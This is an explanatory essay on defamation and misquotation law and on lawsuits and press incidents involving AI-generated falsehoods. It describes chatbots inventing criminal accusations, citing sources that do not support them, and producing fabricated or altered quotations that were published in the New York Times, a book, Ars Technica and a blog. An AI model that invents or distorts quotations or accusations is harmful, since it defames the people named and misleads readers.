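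The lawyer James Goodale, in *Communications and Media Law*, pointed out that the Supreme Court had left open whether a writer is liable if they know that the words have changed but don't realise that the meaning has. Goodale thought that such a writer should not be liable, because the falsehood lies in the changed meaning.

Courts also examine each publisher's knowledge separately. Alfred A. Knopf published Malcolm's articles as a book after Masson had complained about them, and still won without a trial.

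### Exact words that defame

Kennedy observed that a quotation can distort a speaker's meaning even if the speaker said every word of it. A federal appeals court applied this to television in a case about Frederick Price, a wealthy Californian preacher. In 2007 the American network ABC said Price "boasts" about his wealth, and showed him saying he lived in a 25-room mansion and owned a yacht, a jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. In the full sermon, Price was speaking as an imaginary rich man who was spiritually unfulfilled. ABC apologised, and Price sued.

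The trial court dismissed the case, finding the clip "substantially true" because Price was rich. Judge Schroeder disagreed in *Price v. Stossel* (2010), explaining that a court must compare the meaning of a published quotation with what the speaker meant at the time, not with other facts about the speaker. The appeals court revived the claim but did not decide whether ABC had acted with actual malice or whether Price had suffered any damage.

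Donald Trump's lawsuit over the BBC's *Panorama* edit raises a similar issue. The programme joined distant parts of his speech and left out a section in which he said he wanted supporters to demonstrate peacefully, according to TribLive's *BBC seeks to dismiss Trump's $10B defamation lawsuit in a Florida court*. The BBC denies defamation. In November 2026 a federal judge let the libel claim go ahead, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026). The judge found that Trump had plausibly alleged actual malice, which he still has to prove.

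The lawyer Alan Dershowitz sued CNN over how its commentators described his argument at Trump's first impeachment trial. He had told the Senate that a president's wish to be re-elected did not by itself make a deal with a foreign country impeachable, but that such a deal would be unlawful if what the president asked for was illegal. CNN commentators said that, on this argument, presidents could do essentially whatever they wanted to get elected. Dershowitz accused the network of deliberately leaving out the limits he had stated. Judge Grant (2025), in *Alan Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, ruled for CNN because nothing showed that the commentators had doubted their own accounts. CNN had also broadcast his full remarks.

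Dershowitz's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court whether systematically omitting a speaker's qualifications is itself proof of actual malice. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, which left the actual malice standard in place. Justice Thomas (2026), dissenting with Justice Neil Gorsuch in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, called for the Court to reconsider the whole standard.

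A writer can also defame someone by placing true facts side by side. In a California case that Schroeder discusses, ABC connected an antique dealer to a convicted felon, said the dealer was "reportedly" out of town during a criminal investigation, and said he would not reveal where he had got a candelabra. A viewer could reasonably conclude that he had dealt in stolen goods. An AI summary could create a similar impression by combining accurate quotations from unrelated articles. Not every American state has readily allowed such claims. *Justice White for the Eighth Circuit* (Hannah, 1996) reported that a federal court had allowed one under Minnesota law, at least for private individuals, although earlier decisions there had seemed unfavourable.

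### Repeating an accusation

A quotation can also harm someone the speaker accuses. Suppose the made-up minister Ellen Varga tells a newspaper reporter that a named contractor bribed a safety inspector. Under the republication rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory accusation is responsible for it much as if they had made it. If the accusation is false, quoting Varga exactly and naming her is therefore not a defence on its own. In the United States, however, the contractor must still prove that the newspaper was at fault.

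If Varga makes the accusation before a parliamentary committee, the fair-report privilege will usually protect the newspaper. The privilege covers fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings and documents, because the public needs to know what officials say even when they are wrong. Its details vary between states and countries. The account need not be word for word, but changing "may have bribed" to "bribed" could lose the protection. So could leaving out the committee, since readers would not know the account was of an official proceeding. The attribution drift that Hagar and colleagues observed in AI assistants could even make it appear that the newspaper itself was accusing the contractor.

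Even then, a public official who sues must prove actual malice. *Time* magazine once summarised a government commission's account of police brutality without mentioning that it came from allegations in a civil complaint. The Supreme Court overturned a libel judgment against the magazine, partly because the commission had been unclear about how far it believed the allegations.

### Böll and Eppler

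German constitutional law starts from the speaker's right of personality, which the courts derive from human dignity and the right to develop one's personality freely. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll* decision (1980) concerned a television commentary broadcast in 1974, after terrorists had murdered a senior Berlin judge. The commentator, whom the University of Freiburg identifies as Matthias Walden, blamed the novelist Heinrich Böll, among others, for encouraging violence. Walden said Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only "residues of rotting power", and had accused it of hunting terrorists mercilessly.

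Böll sued and won 40,000 marks on appeal. Germany's highest civil court reversed that ruling. It accepted that Böll had never said "dungheap", but thought the other two quotations were mostly defensible readings of what he had said and written. The Federal Constitutional Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, and that critics who interpret an ambiguous remark must make clear that they are doing so. The court reasoned that a quotation has the force of a fact, so misquoting people makes them appear to give evidence against themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) still cited the decision as its authority on reproducing quotations.

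The commentary had also attacked Böll's honour. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980), issued on the same day as the decision in Böll's case, involved no such attack. The Christian Democrats had given their campaigners a model speech claiming that Erhard Eppler, who led the rival Social Democrats in Baden-Württemberg, wanted to test the economy's resilience. The court held that falsely attributed words can violate people's right to decide how they present themselves in public, even if the words are not dishonourable. Whether they do depends on the speaker's self-image, not on how other people see the speaker.

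Eppler nevertheless lost, because he had the burden of proof and the lower court could not establish whether he had made the remark. His opponents still had to specify when, how and to whom he had made it. A publisher relying on an AI answer with no source or date would find it difficult to give those details.

The German and American courts agree that a defensible interpretation of someone's words does not belong in quotation marks. But Kennedy thought a strict rule would require a radical change in journalism, while the German judges saw no serious difficulty in quoting people accurately. Recordings and automatic transcripts have made the German view more convincing for public speeches than it was in 1980.

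### Three altered quotations

The quotations below are made up. In the earlier example, Varga told the committee, "The night trains are, in my view, a poor use of public money. If passengers come back this summer, I will keep them." Suppose a newspaper carelessly copies each altered version from an AI assistant without suspecting an error. Varga holds office in the country concerned and can prove what she said.

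| Altered quotation | Likely US answer | Likely German answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The night trains are, I think, a poor use of public money." | Lawful, because the meaning is the same | Lawful, because it hardly affects how Varga presents herself |
| "If passengers come back this summer, I will privatise them." | Lawful, because the new meaning is not defamatory | Unlawful if it conflicts with the public image Varga has chosen |
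| "If passengers come back this summer, I will hide the figures." | Defamatory, but Varga loses without actual malice | Unlawful, because it attacks Varga's honour with words she never said |

Privatisation is an ordinary political position, so Varga would probably lose an American libel case even if an editor had changed the word on purpose. In Germany she could rely on *Eppler* even if many voters supported privatisation.

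For the third quotation, the result in an American court depends on what the newspaper knew. If an editor had read the transcript and changed the words anyway, Varga could win. A German court could find a violation even if the error was careless, but the Constitutional Court indicated in *Böll* that damages may require a severe interference or grave fault.

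## Court cases over what chatbots said about people

The *Masson*, *Böll* and *Eppler* cases all concerned words that people had chosen to publish. Since 2023, people have also sued AI companies over false statements generated by the companies' models. The law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine such libel claims in American courts by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Most of the main cases concern accusations that a model made up, but a few concern real documents that it misreported. No plaintiff in these cases complains that a model changed the plaintiff's own words.

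*AI and Your Business*, a guide for companies by the law firm BCLP, lists "libel by misquote" as one of four likely kinds of case. This category includes quotations that are wrong by even a word or two, and quotations credited to the wrong person. Another kind is libel by omission, where a missing fact changes the meaning of a true statement. But the early lawsuits in the guide illustrate only the other two kinds, which involve invented facts and facts about different people mixed together.

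Misquoted speakers probably have less reason to sue than people falsely accused of crimes. A false report of a murder conviction is easy to disprove and obviously harmful, whereas an altered quotation is libellous in the United States only if the change materially affects the meaning and damages the speaker's reputation. The speaker may also never find out about the misquotation.

| Case | False output | Real source | Latest stage |
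|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A gun-rights group had accused Walters of embezzlement | A legal complaint that did not mention Walters | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Starbuck had committed or faced accusations of serious crimes | None, according to Starbuck | Allowed to proceed, July 2026 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company | Web pages that, according to the company, reported no such lawsuit | Sent back to a state court |
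| *Keene v. Google* | Keene was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia" | An article that, according to Keene, did not say so | Partly allowed to proceed, September 2026 |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Two publishers were known for dubious practices | A warning about another company | Preliminary order against Google, 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and X | A federal court had found that Grybniak committed fraud | A regulator's fraud allegations, which no court had upheld | New claims, June 2026 |

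### Invented accusations

The defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* arose from a false ChatGPT summary of a real lawsuit. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against Washington State's attorney general. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT generated a summary in which the foundation's founder accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and the real complaint did not mention him, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* explains.

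Riehl had asked about a real complaint, but the accusation appeared nowhere in it. The chatbot invented it, but a reader could easily mistake it for a report of a court document. Walters sued in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in October 2025. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists 22 outputs from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They include false accusations of sexual assault, a made-up criminal record and claims about an ex-wife who does not exist. Several falsely placed Starbuck at the 2021 US Capitol riot. Starbuck says Google's AI also made up the sources it gave for its claims. Google has not argued that any of the outputs were true. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss the case.

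*Wolf River Electric v. Google* concerns real links attached to a claim they did not support. Some of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River, a solar contractor in the state. According to the complaint, as described in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, Google's summary cited numerous sources, but none reported such a lawsuit. Four of the company's officers are also suing because some of the summaries named them.

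The company filed its lawsuit in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved it to a federal court. A federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of such cases. That ruling settled only which court should hear the case.

### False claims credited to Wikipedia

James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. In his complaint, he alleges that Google stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. He also alleges that the Wikipedia article did not say he was serving a life sentence, so his complaint covers both a false claim about him and a false attribution to Wikipedia.

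In *Black Bird*, Keene is sent to prison for a drug offence and tries to win the confidence of a man serving a life sentence. Google's model may have attributed that man's life sentence to Keene. If so, the error was a misattribution rather than an invention, but the court has not established how it arose.

In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of Keene's case to proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint that Keene filed on 14 October. The complaint adds AI Overviews from June to September 2026, including one that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and one that said he had received a ten-year sentence for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene denies having been a kingpin and says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. The two statements look more like exaggerations of a real criminal record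 than inventions.

### Real documents, wrongly reported

The clearest distortion in these cases concerns Sergii Grybniak. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens that raised about $600,000. A federal court found that he had failed to register the sale, but did not decide the fraud allegations because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay $100,000.

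In lawsuits against Google and X, whose chatbot is Grok, Grybniak says their models wrote that a federal court had found fraud. Volokh compared a sample of Grok's output with the record. The sample was correct that the SEC had alleged fraud, but apparently wrong that a court had found it.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a misattributed quotation. The accusation was real, but the model attributed it to an institution with more authority. Readers know that someone a regulator accuses of fraud may have an answer, but they will probably assume the question is settled if they are told that a court found fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that people often bring this sort of claim against newspapers.

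Grybniak could still lose, because Google and X could argue that the gist of their summaries was true. The settlement bars him from violating two provisions of the securities laws on misleading investors, though neither requires an intention to deceive. The companies would find it harder to defend the words "a federal court ruling".

The German case also began with a real document, a warning about another company, as UTS (2026), an Australian university, explains. Users who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam" saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps, poor customer service and locked content. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that Google's AI had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud.

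Google argued that it was only passing on information from other websites. German law and the European Union's Digital Services Act protect a search engine that lists other people's pages, unless someone has notified it of an obvious violation and it has failed to act. The Munich court found that the Overview made "independent, new, and substantive statements". Some of them did not appear in the search results, according to extracts on Kip Currier's blog, so suing the linked websites would not have corrected them. The court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine.

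The ruling fits the distinction between a search result and a paraphrase. A search engine that shows a sentence from a warning is displaying someone else's words, but a summary is a new text that can contain new mistakes. The same reasoning would probably apply to an altered quotation, since the altered sentence does not appear on the linked page either. It would apply less clearly to an exact quotation shown without its context.

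The publishers obtained their order early in the case. In *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet*, Belanger (2026) calls the ruling preliminary, so a later decision could still reverse it.

Section 230, an American statute, also protects online services that carry other people's content. But Google did not rely on it when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case. Google argued only that Starbuck had failed to allege enough about readers, actual malice and damages, and it accepted, for the purposes of that motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

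### Text that publishers never wrote

Publishers have used trade mark law to challenge a different kind of misattribution, in which an AI answer credits them with text they did not publish. Encyclopaedia Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster have sued OpenAI partly on this basis. Reed Smith's *Citation Frustration Part II* explains that they accuse ChatGPT of displaying made-up text alongside their famous names, which they say misleads people about who wrote it. They also object to undisclosed omissions, which resemble quotes taken out of context because the publisher's name stays on incomplete text.

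The two publishers had sued Perplexity, an AI search company, about six months earlier. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* had already brought a similar claim against it in October 2024. In one of their examples, Perplexity's answer repeated two paragraphs of a *Post* article word for word and then added five that were not in the article, so a reader who checked only the beginning would have found an exact match.

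These claims rely on the Lanham Act, the main US trade mark statute. A publisher can argue that people are likely to be confused about where the false text came from, or that the text weakens a famous name. It does not have to show that the text insulted it or that the AI company acted with actual malice, so the Act fits harmless-looking text that a publisher never wrote better than libel law does. The publishers also accuse the companies of copying in the same lawsuits, which raises separate questions under copyright law.

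### Whether a disclaimer is enough

AI companies often argue that users know chatbots' answers may be wrong. In *Walters*, OpenAI pointed to its warnings and suggested that output based on probabilities can never be a statement of fact, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. The argument about probabilities would protect almost anything a language model writes, including a correct answer that the company wants people to trust.

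Judge Cason ruled more narrowly, holding that a reasonable reader "in [the journalist]'s position" could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Riehl, the journalist, was unusually well informed. He sat on the foundation's board, knew Walters, and had seen OpenAI's warnings. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the information available to that version of ChatGPT. Within 90 minutes, he knew the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

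AEI, an American think tank, welcomed the result because it gives companies a reason to disclose their products' weaknesses. OpenAI's terms, for example, tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information. A rule that punished companies for such warnings would be perverse. But if a general warning were always enough to protect a company, it would have little legal reason to fix a particular error after learning about it.

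Walters replied that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people expect such tools to provide facts, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. Volokh has also argued, in Reason's *Large Libel Models* series, that a notice saying output may be erroneous does not rule out liability. OpenAI once warned that false answers can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. A disclaimer does not solve this problem, because it applies equally to every sentence and doesn't help readers find the wrong ones.

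Google has had less success with the disclaimer defence so far. In January 2026 it told the court in Keene's case that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Judge Durkin found that the parties still disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. In *Starbuck*, Google asked Adams to consider its warnings, but Adams did not know their wording, how prominent they were or which users had seen them. Neither judge ruled that a properly displayed disclaimer would fail.

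Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, says that *Walters* is worth revisiting both for what it decided and for what it left unresolved. One open question is how a court would treat an ordinary reader who has no special knowledge and trusts a false answer. This question is harder for the companies when the answer quotes a politician. Quotation marks and a link to a newspaper imply that the words are exact, while a small notice elsewhere on the page warns that anything in the answer may be wrong. A court could reasonably give more weight to the quotation marks and link, because they apply to those specific words.

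### Proof that someone else read it

A libel claim requires that someone other than the person defamed read the statement. Lawyers call this publication, even if the statement appeared only in a private message. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT was "a private drafting tool" that helped users write their own content. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case at that stage but gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The refusal therefore offers little guidance for later cases.

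Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. Starbuck said the outputs had reached his children and colleagues. He also said two people had approached him in 2025, one to ask about the assault accusations and one who believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them in the complaint, though his lawyer accepted that they would eventually have to testify.

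Starbuck's largest number for how many users had received false information about him from Google's AI, 2,843,917, came from an output of the AI itself. This is very weak evidence, because a language model can generate a precise number without any record behind it, and Starbuck himself argues that Google's AI makes things up. Adams accepted the number only as a possibility, because a Delaware judge must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour when deciding whether to dismiss a case. Google's records would be much better evidence if they show which users received the outputs.

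Other plaintiffs say readers acted on what they read. In a case against Google, a man named Murray says his cleaners stopped coming after their mother learned of false sexual accusations in Google's AI output. The complaint, quoted in Spill's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, says she barred them from his home. Wolf River's founder said customers who saw such a warning were nearly impossible to win back, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*.

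These allegations also bear on another part of *Walters*, which Google interpreted as requiring proof that a reader actually believed the false statement. Adams replied that Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory. Under that standard, Riehl's disbelief might not have defeated the same claim in Delaware, although a court there would still have considered whether a reasonable reader could take the output as fact.

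### What the company knew

Companies can argue that nobody intended to publish a chatbot's false statement, because a model does not know that a statement is false in the sense that libel law requires. In Starbuck's case, however, Adams explained that a public figure must eventually prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, not just in the organisation as a whole.

Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could hallucinate and released it anyway, but he had no evidence that anyone there knew this particular output would probably be false. He also failed to prove negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court feared a different ruling would make a company liable for every error, however careful it had been. The court also considered Walters a public figure, at least on gun rights.

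Later plaintiffs have a stronger argument because they complained to the company first. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs on 14 August. Keene says he complained in May and June 2025, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". Grybniak says false statements continued after he contacted both companies. In Munich, the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the information, according to ASIS International.

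The letters do not prove actual malice on their own. Adams had not seen Starbuck's letters and did not know which false statements they identified. Starbuck will have to show that the people responsible for the AI's output knew about the errors and could have acted. Google says that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams did not require this in the complaint, but whether Google could have fixed it will matter later, because blocking one sentence does not stop a model from generating the same accusation in other words.

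This would be especially difficult for a misquoted politician. Suppose Ellen Varga, the made-up transport minister, complains that an assistant quotes her as saying "I will hide the figures". The company might block that sentence, but the assistant might produce "We will keep the figures secret" the next day. Varga could argue that the company already knew the accusation was false. The company could reply that it knew about one wrong quotation and had no reason to expect the other. Varga would have a better case if her complaint included the transcript and described the false meaning, not just the exact words.

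Starbuck also says Google's AI admitted that the company had deliberately designed it to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. Adams called the theory "sensational" but allowed it for now, since the court could not yet rule out that an AI tool might understand its own design. The admission deserves little weight without supporting documents, because a model's account of why it made an error is also generated text. Google may also be able to show that Starbuck's questions encouraged the admission.

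Wolf River may have to prove only negligence, not actual malice, if the court treats it as a private plaintiff. It could then argue that a careful company would have checked whether the linked pages mentioned a lawsuit.

### Prompts that lead to a false answer

Google has suggested that some users cause the errors they complain about. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reported a spokesperson's statement that a creative user can prompt a chatbot into producing something misleading. The spokesperson also said most of Starbuck's allegations concerned Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and errors the company had addressed in 2023. But all 22 outputs Adams lists are from 2025.

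The prompting argument is reasonable in some cases. If a user tells a model to write a false biography, the user is mainly responsible for it. The same may be true of someone who keeps asking until a model produces an accusation, then presents it as the answer to an innocent question. Courts need the full conversation to judge this. Adams did not have one for Starbuck's "admission" and would not assume that Starbuck had manipulated the AI.

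The argument is weaker when ordinary searches produce the error, because a company that invites people to search this way can hardly blame their questions for its answers. In the Munich case, Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". Keene says one false answer appeared after a question about his net worth.

A leading question can also produce a false quotation. A user who asks why Varga called the night trains "a waste of public money" has supplied the wrong words, and the assistant may repeat them. But if the user asks what Varga said about the trains and the assistant produces the same quotation, the user did nothing to cause the mistake. In the main cases, no court has yet had to distinguish between these two situations for a quotation.

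### What the courts have decided so far

Quinn Emanuel wrote in *Defamation in the AI Era* (February 2026) that early results favoured AI developers. The rulings for Starbuck and Keene have made the results less one-sided, but both judges decided only that at least part of the lawsuit could continue, not that Google was liable. *Walters* was decided at a later stage, after the parties had gathered evidence, so OpenAI won a judgment in its favour, while neither Starbuck nor Keene has yet won one against Google.

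Delaware also makes it unusually easy to pass this first stage. Adams asked whether Starbuck could possibly succeed, whereas federal courts require a claim to be plausible. The ruling in Keene's case came from a federal court, so it is somewhat stronger support for suing over AI output. Adams expressly avoided the larger questions about how libel law should treat AI (Claims Journal, 2026).

Google wanted the court to apply Tennessee law and argued that Starbuck had not alleged any damage recognised under it. Adams held that emotional distress was enough under that law, and Starbuck had described his fear that someone might attack him or his family because of the false accusations. He will still have to prove that the outputs contributed to that fear, which may be difficult because he was already a controversial public figure and had received death threats before.

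By early December 2026, none of the plaintiffs in these cases had won damages in court. Starbuck had settled an earlier AI libel case against Meta in August 2025, but a settlement is not a finding of liability. The Munich order requires Google to remove statements or risk a fine, but it does not compensate the publishers for past harm. In the amended complaint, Keene demands at least $2.5 million on the first page and what appears to be $250 million later.

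## Published articles and books that carried AI-altered quotations

Distorted quotations are easier to find in published articles and books than in the lawsuits, because a writer or publisher who relied on an AI tool often has to explain afterwards what happened. In four cases from 2026, a tool's wording was printed as somebody's exact words.

### A summary printed as Pierre Poilievre's speech

On 14 April 2026 *The New York Times* published an article about how Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had won a parliamentary majority. Several opposition members had "crossed the floor" to join Carney's Liberals, and the article quoted an angry response from Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief, attributed the words to a speech Poilievre gave in March, but he had not said them.

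The newspaper explained the mistake to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. Stevis-Gridneff had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with a summary of his comments that looked like quotations transcribed from the video. The newspaper would not name the tool.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mistakes in the trade publication Press Gazette, gives both the quotation as first published and the real remark that replaced it.

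| | Printed on 14 April | Real words, added on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| The defectors | "these turncoats" | A member who "goes back on the word they made to their constituents" |
| What should happen | "they should resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow" | "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out" |
| Why | People "sure didn't vote for" a Liberal | To "put the people back in charge of our democracy" |
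| How firmly he put it | As a demand | As "my personal opinion" |
| Occasion | A speech in March | A speech in April |

Both versions are hostile to the defectors and appeal to the voters, but in the false one Poilievre tells the defectors to resign at once, while in the real one he wants voters to have a way of removing them, which would need a new law. The difference mattered politically that week. *Poilievre fires back at questions about his leadership after fourth floor crossing* (Ritchie and Morrison, 2026) covered a press conference Poilievre gave on 9 April in Richmond, British Columbia. He backed petitions to force a by-election but stopped short of promising to try to ban floor crossing, and in 2012 he had voted against a bill to ban it. The replacement quotation probably comes from this press conference.

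The false quotation was still close enough to Poilievre's positions that an editor who followed Canadian politics would have had little reason to doubt it. He told the Canadian Taxpayers Federation, a campaign group, that he had long supported letting voters recall their members of Parliament. A commentator in Routine Proceedings' *Roundup* (2026) complained on 10 April that Poilievre would now insist on by-elections for defectors, which he had never done before. By 22 May, a news story reposted by Unpublished (2026) reported that he had said one defector, Marilyn Gladu, should resign and seek a new seat.

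The wording was invented, since none of its striking phrases appear in Poilievre's real remark. It was a poor paraphrase in quotation marks, giving a harsher version of views he really held. It is unclear what the tool was summarising. The newspaper's spokesperson said it summarised his comments in a speech, while the editors' note said it summarised his views about Canadian politics, which could have come from years of coverage. Nobody outside the newspaper can settle this without seeing the tool's full answer.

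The tool also got the occasion wrong. Stevis-Gridneff wanted recent remarks, and a lively, genuine quotation was easy to find. Poilievre had spoken to reporters in Richmond five days before the article appeared, and CTV News quoted him there accusing Carney of "robbing people of their voice".

On 15 April, a reader named Iris questioned the quotation in a reply to Stevis-Gridneff's post on Bluesky, a social network. Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches without finding the words. The newspaper published a correction on 1 May, 17 days after publishing the quotation, and told Cyca that it had taken so long because Stevis-Gridneff did not use Bluesky regularly. The quotation had also run in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

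The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, adds that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats "in that speech", meaning the one in April. Tobitt's article, though it is about misquotation, leaves out "in that speech" and reports only that he had not referred to "turncoats", which shows that human reporters lose qualifiers too.

### Real and invented words in *The Future of Truth*

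Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out on 12 May 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026). A week later, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts the newspaper reviewed. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements.

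| Person quoted | What the book printed | What the newspaper found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing language models to a mirror | Swisher "never said that" | Invented quotation |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two passages credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* | Barrett said that neither is in the book and that both are wrong | Invented quotations |
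| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | A passage credited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | Broussard said it in a 2023 radio interview | Real words, wrong occasion |
| Lee McIntyre, researcher in the philosophy of science | Two fragments about efforts to undermine truth | The first is accurate, but McIntyre had not said the second verbatim | Real and false words mixed |

Broussard's quotation has the right words and the right speaker, but it does not appear in *Artificial Unintelligence*. A reader who looked for it there could reasonably decide that AI had made it up. Broussard was also unsure at first, and told the newspaper that it was either a hallucination or a misattributed quotation. People don't remember everything they have said in interviews, so a checker who relies only on the speaker's memory may reject a genuine quotation.

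McIntyre's case is harder to spot because the doubtful quotation follows an accurate one. The book accurately quoted him as describing "a form of ideological supremacy", then added that its aim was "to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre did not recall ever using the phrase "societal value", though he thought the idea fitted his work and would have been acceptable without quotation marks.

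Barrett objected to the ideas as well as the wording. The book quoted her as saying that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth", but she holds that they are not reactions at all. The sentence sounds like a popular summary of her research, and a reader who knew the subject only slightly would probably have accepted it.

The newspaper first asked Rosenbaum about the quotations on 17 May. The next evening he admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and promised to correct future editions, though this won't fix the copies people already own.

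### A blog post paraphrased at Ars Technica

In February 2026 Ars Technica, an American technology news site, retracted an article that attributed false quotations to Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. Tobitt quotes a detailed account from Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who had been working while ill.

Edwards wanted to add material from Shambaugh's new blog post to a draft. He tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to copy out useful passages word for word. A content policy stopped the tool from processing the post, which described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why the tool hadn't worked. A paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in his outline notes, and he put it into the article as a direct quotation without checking it against the blog post.

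He had the source text throughout and could have caught the error by searching the post for each quotation. The mistake seems to have happened when the words entered his notes. He had set out to collect verbatim passages, so he had reason to assume the notes contained them.

Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief of Ars Technica, called the quotations "fabricated", but Edwards said they were altered versions of something Shambaugh had written. The difference doesn't excuse them, since Shambaugh had not written the words in quotation marks. Ars Technica fired Edwards. Fisher apologised to Shambaugh and said a review of recent work had found no other problems.

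### Vandermeersch's summaries

Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis Ireland, wrote a blog about journalism. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports, and relied on the summaries without checking the originals. In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, which he had once edited, reported that 15 of 53 posts contained quotations that its journalist Menno van den Bos could not verify.

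Vandermeersch admitted that he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" and should have presented them as paraphrases. He said some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation of what people had said. That could explain distorted quotations from real interviews, such as an interview with the editor of *The New York Times* that he had summarised with AI.

It does not explain his quotations of eight people from a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review, an American magazine about the press. According to the magazine, none of the quotations appeared in the project. Van den Bos could not find them anywhere else either. One of the eight, who co-hosts a podcast connected with the issue, denied having said the words. These quotations look like inventions rather than paraphrases of real remarks.

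The correction was slow. Vandermeersch had noticed some of the AI-generated quotations, in two articles, late in 2025 but left them uncorrected. Mediahuis, which also owns *NRC*, suspended him from the journalism fellowship he had taken up after leaving as chief executive.

### New rules and old ones

Ars Technica changed its rules the most. Its policy already banned AI-generated material except for clearly labelled demonstrations, but Edwards had meant to use the tool only to help him collect references. Under the new guidelines, reporters may not use AI to "generate, extract, or summarise" anything they then attribute to a named source, including paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views. Attributed material must also come from interviews, transcripts or documents that the reporter has reviewed.

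Edwards had asked for extraction but got a paraphrase, and the two look the same in a reporter's notes. A program could copy a sentence correctly, and a reporter could check it in seconds, but the ban on extraction is easier to follow on a bad day than an instruction to be careful.

Under *The New York Times*'s existing policy, any use of generative AI must begin with information its journalists have vetted, and editors must review the results. Asking a tool to find out what a politician said does not fit this policy well, because the reporter has nothing to vet until the tool answers. After the correction, the newspaper emailed its freelancers about AI, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, and Pugliese published the text in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. Freelancers may not submit anything that AI has generated, modified or enhanced, and may use the tools only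 in limited ways, such as high-level brainstorming.

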